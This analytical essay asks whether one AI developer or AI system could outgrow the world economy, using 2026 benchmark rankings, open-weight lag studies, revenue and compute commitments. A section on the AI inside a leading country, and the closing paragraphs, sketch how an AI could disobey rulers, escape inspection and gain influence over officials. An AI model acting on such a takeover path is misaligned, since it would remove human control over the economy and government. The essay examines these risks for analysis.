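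Binder seems right that physical output is the better measure of power, since services such as restaurants don't help a country defend itself. But he assumes in his tables that AI can already run a mine or repair a furnace, which the economists doubt. Someone who reposted an interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), remarked that he shows that an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections to growth above 30% a year, including regulation, physical limits and people's preference for human-made goods. They found most of them weak, put the odds of such growth this century at about even, and thought nobody should be very confident either way.

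Political resistance to AI and robots could help one country get ahead. If most countries kept robots out by law, that would help a country that allowed them more than any export control would. Davidson told Benjamin Jones that if only one region let AI and robots run its economy, the others would have to follow or watch that region come to dominate world output.

### The AI inside the leader

For an AI to dominate in any of these cases, it would have to control most of the leader's machines. In Davidson's German example, no single AI does, because several companies' AIs compete for the work and could report on one another. The risk would be much greater with a coup or a monopoly, because a small group that wanted to stop secrets from spreading would have good reason to use a single AI that it trusted and shut out the others. That would remove the AIs best able to notice or resist a takeover.

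The AI would also need aims of its own and real control over the machines, which legally belong to somebody else. Automation would make that control easier to get. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Binder worries that governments will stop needing their citizens, and writes that "full automation could make every state a petrostate", able to ignore its people. But the rulers would then depend on the AI for everything their citizens used to provide. If it stopped obeying them, they would have no workforce to replace it or army to fight it.

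People could still switch the AI off while it was small, if they were willing to give up some growth. If a country's economy doubled every year, stopping its AI for a month to inspect it would leave the economy about 6% smaller than if the AI had kept running. If the economy doubled every month, it would end up half the size. A country with only a narrow majority of the world economy could lose that majority in either case, so the AI might be least likely to be inspected when it was gaining power fastest.

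## The leading AI companies in 2026: is one pulling away?

Anthropic and OpenAI are the closest real examples of agents whose growth compounds quickly inside a much larger economy. Both are *frontier developers*, companies that train the most capable AI models of their day, and the income of each has grown several-fold in about a year. If either were on course to outgrow everyone else, its models should be getting further ahead of its rivals', and its share of the world's income and computing power should be rising.

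### First place and second place

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines the results of several benchmarks into a score called the Intelligence Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place on June 9, 2026, and at one stage led by four points. In mid-July, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 59 to Fable's 60. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was third with 57. Six developers had a model scoring above 50, up from two in early June.

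Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 at the start of September. About eight days later, Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra tied with it at roughly 40% of the cost per task. By December 3, Anthropic was ahead again with Claude Fable 5.2, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which used a different index. So Anthropic was first or joint first on each of these dates, but OpenAI almost caught up within about a month in the summer and fully caught up within days in the autumn. In *AI 2027*, by comparison, OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind.

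Longer records don't show one company pulling away either. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, still has the longest stay at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap between the top models shrank during 2025, and that the gap between the best American and Chinese models almost disappeared.

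Part of this narrowing may come from the tests. No model can score more than full marks, so the leaders' scores bunch together as a test becomes easy for them. Testers then switch to harder questions, which makes scores from different dates hard to compare. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on the July version of the index but 50 on a later version. Counting the days a rival takes to reach the same score is less sensitive to this problem.

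### Models that anyone can download

Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, counted days in this way for *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the weights so anyone with enough chips can run them. For each model, he counted back from the day its weights came out to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as well.

| Open-weight model | Weights released | Days behind closed models |
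|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Mid-2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

The lags show no clear trend in either direction, since the last two releases came within a month of each other and have the shortest and longest lags.

The lag also changes from day to day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on December 3, and by then its lag had grown from 64 days to 93.

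Averages over many models are steadier. Epoch AI estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026, or 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It had earlier measured a lag of three months and 7 points.

The measured gap depends on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on public ones, but by 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers may train on public test questions, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably more accurate. The studies also disagree about how the gap has changed over time. *How far behind are open models?* finds that it was smallest in January 2025, while *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that it was largest, at nearly ten months, only a few weeks earlier.

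Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares open and closed models using METR's measure of task length. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could, which put open models about 4.4 months behind. But the length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months. This forecast is fragile because both rates depend on a small number of models, but it points to a narrowing gap rather than a runaway lead.

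Kokotajlo thought a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be decisive. A four-month lead barely falls within that range, and the low end assumes that technological progress speeds up a hundredfold.

### Two proofs on one day

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Roughly, this means that some formulas that are easy to write down take an enormous number of additions and multiplications to compute. Researchers had been trying to prove it since the late 1970s. Both companies also supplied versions of their proofs that a computer could check.

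OpenAI probably had its proof before it saw Anthropic's, since it had a checkable version ready the same day. If so, each company had a model good enough to solve the problem without the other's secrets, and perfect security at one wouldn't have stopped the other. Rivals who train similar networks on similar data may keep arriving at the same ideas, even if nobody carries secrets between them as Samuel Slater carried British textile designs to America.

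A less reassuring possibility is that one company finished weeks earlier and published only when it saw that it was about to lose the credit. Outsiders can't rule this out, because they see only when a company releases a result. A company also has to publish a proof to gain prestige from it, whereas a better way of training models is worth more if kept secret. Simultaneous proofs are therefore good evidence that the companies' models have similar abilities, but weaker evidence about their secret methods.

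### Revenue compared with the world

OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $100 billion a year by July 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Superforecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. Even in the *AI 2027* scenario, the largest company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. But the leader's margin over its rivals has been smaller than in that scenario.

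World output is about $120 trillion a year, so $100 billion is about 1/1,200 of it. The two companies' revenue would have to double about ten times relative to the rest of the world's output to match it. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that their combined revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and grew 3.5 times in the first eight months of 2026. If it kept tripling every year, those ten doublings would take between six and seven years. You and Bye did a similar calculation, but called it very naive and not a reasonable forecast.

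But the two companies are rivals, so a growth story about one has to count the other as part of the rest of the world. The figures below are annual rates. The OpenAI figures in the first two rows are the combined total minus Anthropic's revenue.

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic relative to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $1 billion | About $6 billion | 0.17 |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | About $21 billion | 0.43 |
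| Summer 2026 | $65 billion | Just over $40 billion | 1.6 |

The ratio of Anthropic's revenue to OpenAI's went through almost two doublings in about seven months of 2026. That is the year's best evidence that one company was pulling away, but the growth soon slowed. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That is equivalent to $67 billion a year, barely more than the rate it had reportedly reached by the end of July, so its revenue can't have grown much in August and September. Mowshowitz thought customers had disliked several of Anthropic's models and been impressed by Astra, but he expected growth to pick up again.

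Revenue is a poor measure of power. Walmart takes in about ten times as much as Anthropic, mostly by reselling other companies' goods, but it isn't seen as a candidate to dominate the world. Revenue also depends on competition. If a rival offers an equally good model at 40% of the cost, both companies may have to cut prices, and their revenue could fall while their AIs become more capable and more widely used. A company also earns nothing directly from the AIs that do its own research. Christiano's point about resources that suddenly gain importance applies here, because a company with 0.05% of world output may have a far larger share of the world's ability to improve AI.

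Growth might also slow for ordinary reasons. You and Bye think coding agents may have become useful enough in late 2025 to set off a burst of adoption that will fade as ChatGPT's did. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023, then threefold in 2024. How long the growth lasts would then depend on how many more such thresholds of usefulness AI has to cross.

The economists Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings, who argue that AI is a bubble, cite estimates in *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (2026) that the industry needs an extra $2.4 trillion to $3 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 to justify its spending on infrastructure, five to six times what it earns now. If revenue tripled each year, that would take about a year and a half. Growth could slow to around 50% a year and the industry would still get there by 2030. But at 50% a year, ten relative doublings would take about 19 years,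 so AI could be a very good investment without bringing any company close to dominance in the near future.

### Other people's computers

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on November 19 and raised $81 billion, more than any company before it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that it was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of the day, compared with $3.6 trillion for the chip designer Nvidia and $5.1 trillion for Apple. Investors evidently expect it to be one of the world's largest companies, but a company they expected to earn half of world output would be worth far more than Apple. (They may also doubt that shares would be worth much in a world that an AI controlled.)

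That $1.75 trillion is mostly a claim on future profits. Cloud companies own the data centres and chips that Anthropic's models run on (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Google, Amazon and Microsoft each own far more computing power than Anthropic or OpenAI. By October, Anthropic had promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, 82% of it from Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, SpaceXAI and Microsoft. All four develop their own models, so Anthropic rents most of its computers from competitors.

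These contracts help a leader, because chips reserved for Anthropic aren't available to anyone else. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* notes that Google's deal reportedly covers up to a million of Google's own chips and more than a gigawatt of power. But the contracts can also end. SpaceX charges Anthropic $1.25 billion a month under an agreement that runs to May 2029 and has a cancellation clause.

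They also commit Anthropic to paying whether or not its customers stay. By November it had promised to spend $900.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due within twelve months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). The $70.7 billion is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic's cash, including proceeds from the share sale, covers about a quarter of the total commitment. Many of its customers can leave with little or no notice, and in June it had only $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract, about two months' worth at the third-quarter rate.

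In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and $2.4 billion on serving its customers. Research is the part of the business where gains compound, and funding it depends on investors and suppliers who expect the next model to be worth the money.

Several suppliers are now investors too. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of TSMC agreed to buy another $26 billion of Anthropic's shares if the public sale went through. Together they design and make chips, produce memory and run data centres. Owning shares gives them a reason to keep Anthropic supplied, but they also sell to its rivals and would lose if one customer squeezed out the others. Supply is already tight, and Epoch AI found that demand for AI-generated text was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. How fast any developer grows therefore depends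 partly on how many chips and how much memory it can get.

Governments also have leverage over AI companies. In early 2026 the American defence department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop limits on military uses of Claude. Anthropic's revenue still more than tripled that quarter. Regulation could matter more than losing favour with a government customer. Mozilla notes that Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer and decided against it. A ban would have protected the leading companies from their cheapest competitors.

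### Losing a lead and keeping one

A developer that sells access to its model also lets rivals train their own models on its answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing this. The leader can block suspicious accounts, but it can't stop answering questions without losing its revenue. Hanson's UberTool faced the same choice between earning revenue and protecting its lead.

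Researchers also take ideas with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and five years later it was earning more than OpenAI. Meta hired several of OpenAI's researchers in 2025 after its models disappointed, and by September 2026 Artificial Analysis ranked Meta's best model behind only those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

A leading company can also choose to slow down. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted better security for its weights and better alignment. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff away from work on more capable models (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

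*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The public scores support his claim. Six weeks is longer than OpenAI took to almost catch up in the summer, and more than a third of the average gap between closed and open-weight models. But the delay applies only to the next generation, and Anthropic can keep improving and selling its current models.

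The decision was also a surprise. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had read Anthropic's prospectus and concluded that the company wouldn't slow down unless the whole industry did. Anthropic told investors in the prospectus that it might lose to its rivals if it failed to get AI to improve itself. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes laws that would limit the speed of AI self-improvement, but he rejects a complete stop because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A company that believes this can give up only part of its lead, so it can't slow down much if its lead is small.

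Anthropic's real lead may be larger than its public one. Globaia explains that METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress was higher than the company's published figure mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. But unreleased models widen the gap only if the leader holds them back longer than its rivals do. If Anthropic and OpenAI both wait three months, the public gap between them is about right, though both are further ahead of everyone else than the public scores show.

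Closed developers may also learn from their customers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that they will train directly on user feedback, which developers who publish weights for others to run can't easily collect. This feedback loop would get stronger as a developer gained users. So far, though, open models have stayed within months of the leaders.

### Whose lead it is

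According to public information up to December 2026, a small group of AI companies is growing far faster than the world economy, but none has pulled far ahead of the others. Anthropic gained a lot on OpenAI in revenue for part of the year, but its models never stayed clearly ahead for long. A company could still pull ahead with an unreleased model or a secret training method, and these figures would not show it.

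We can also learn very little from these figures about an AI acting for itself. Anthropic's founders control the company through a special class of shares, its suppliers own most of the machines, and Claude owns nothing. Anthropic's revenue rises the same way whether the copies of Claude its customers pay for work together or against each other. An AI could also gain influence over officials who already pay for it without increasing its maker's revenue. To detect that, someone would have to study what the copies do with the authority people give them, and whether they use it for the same ends.
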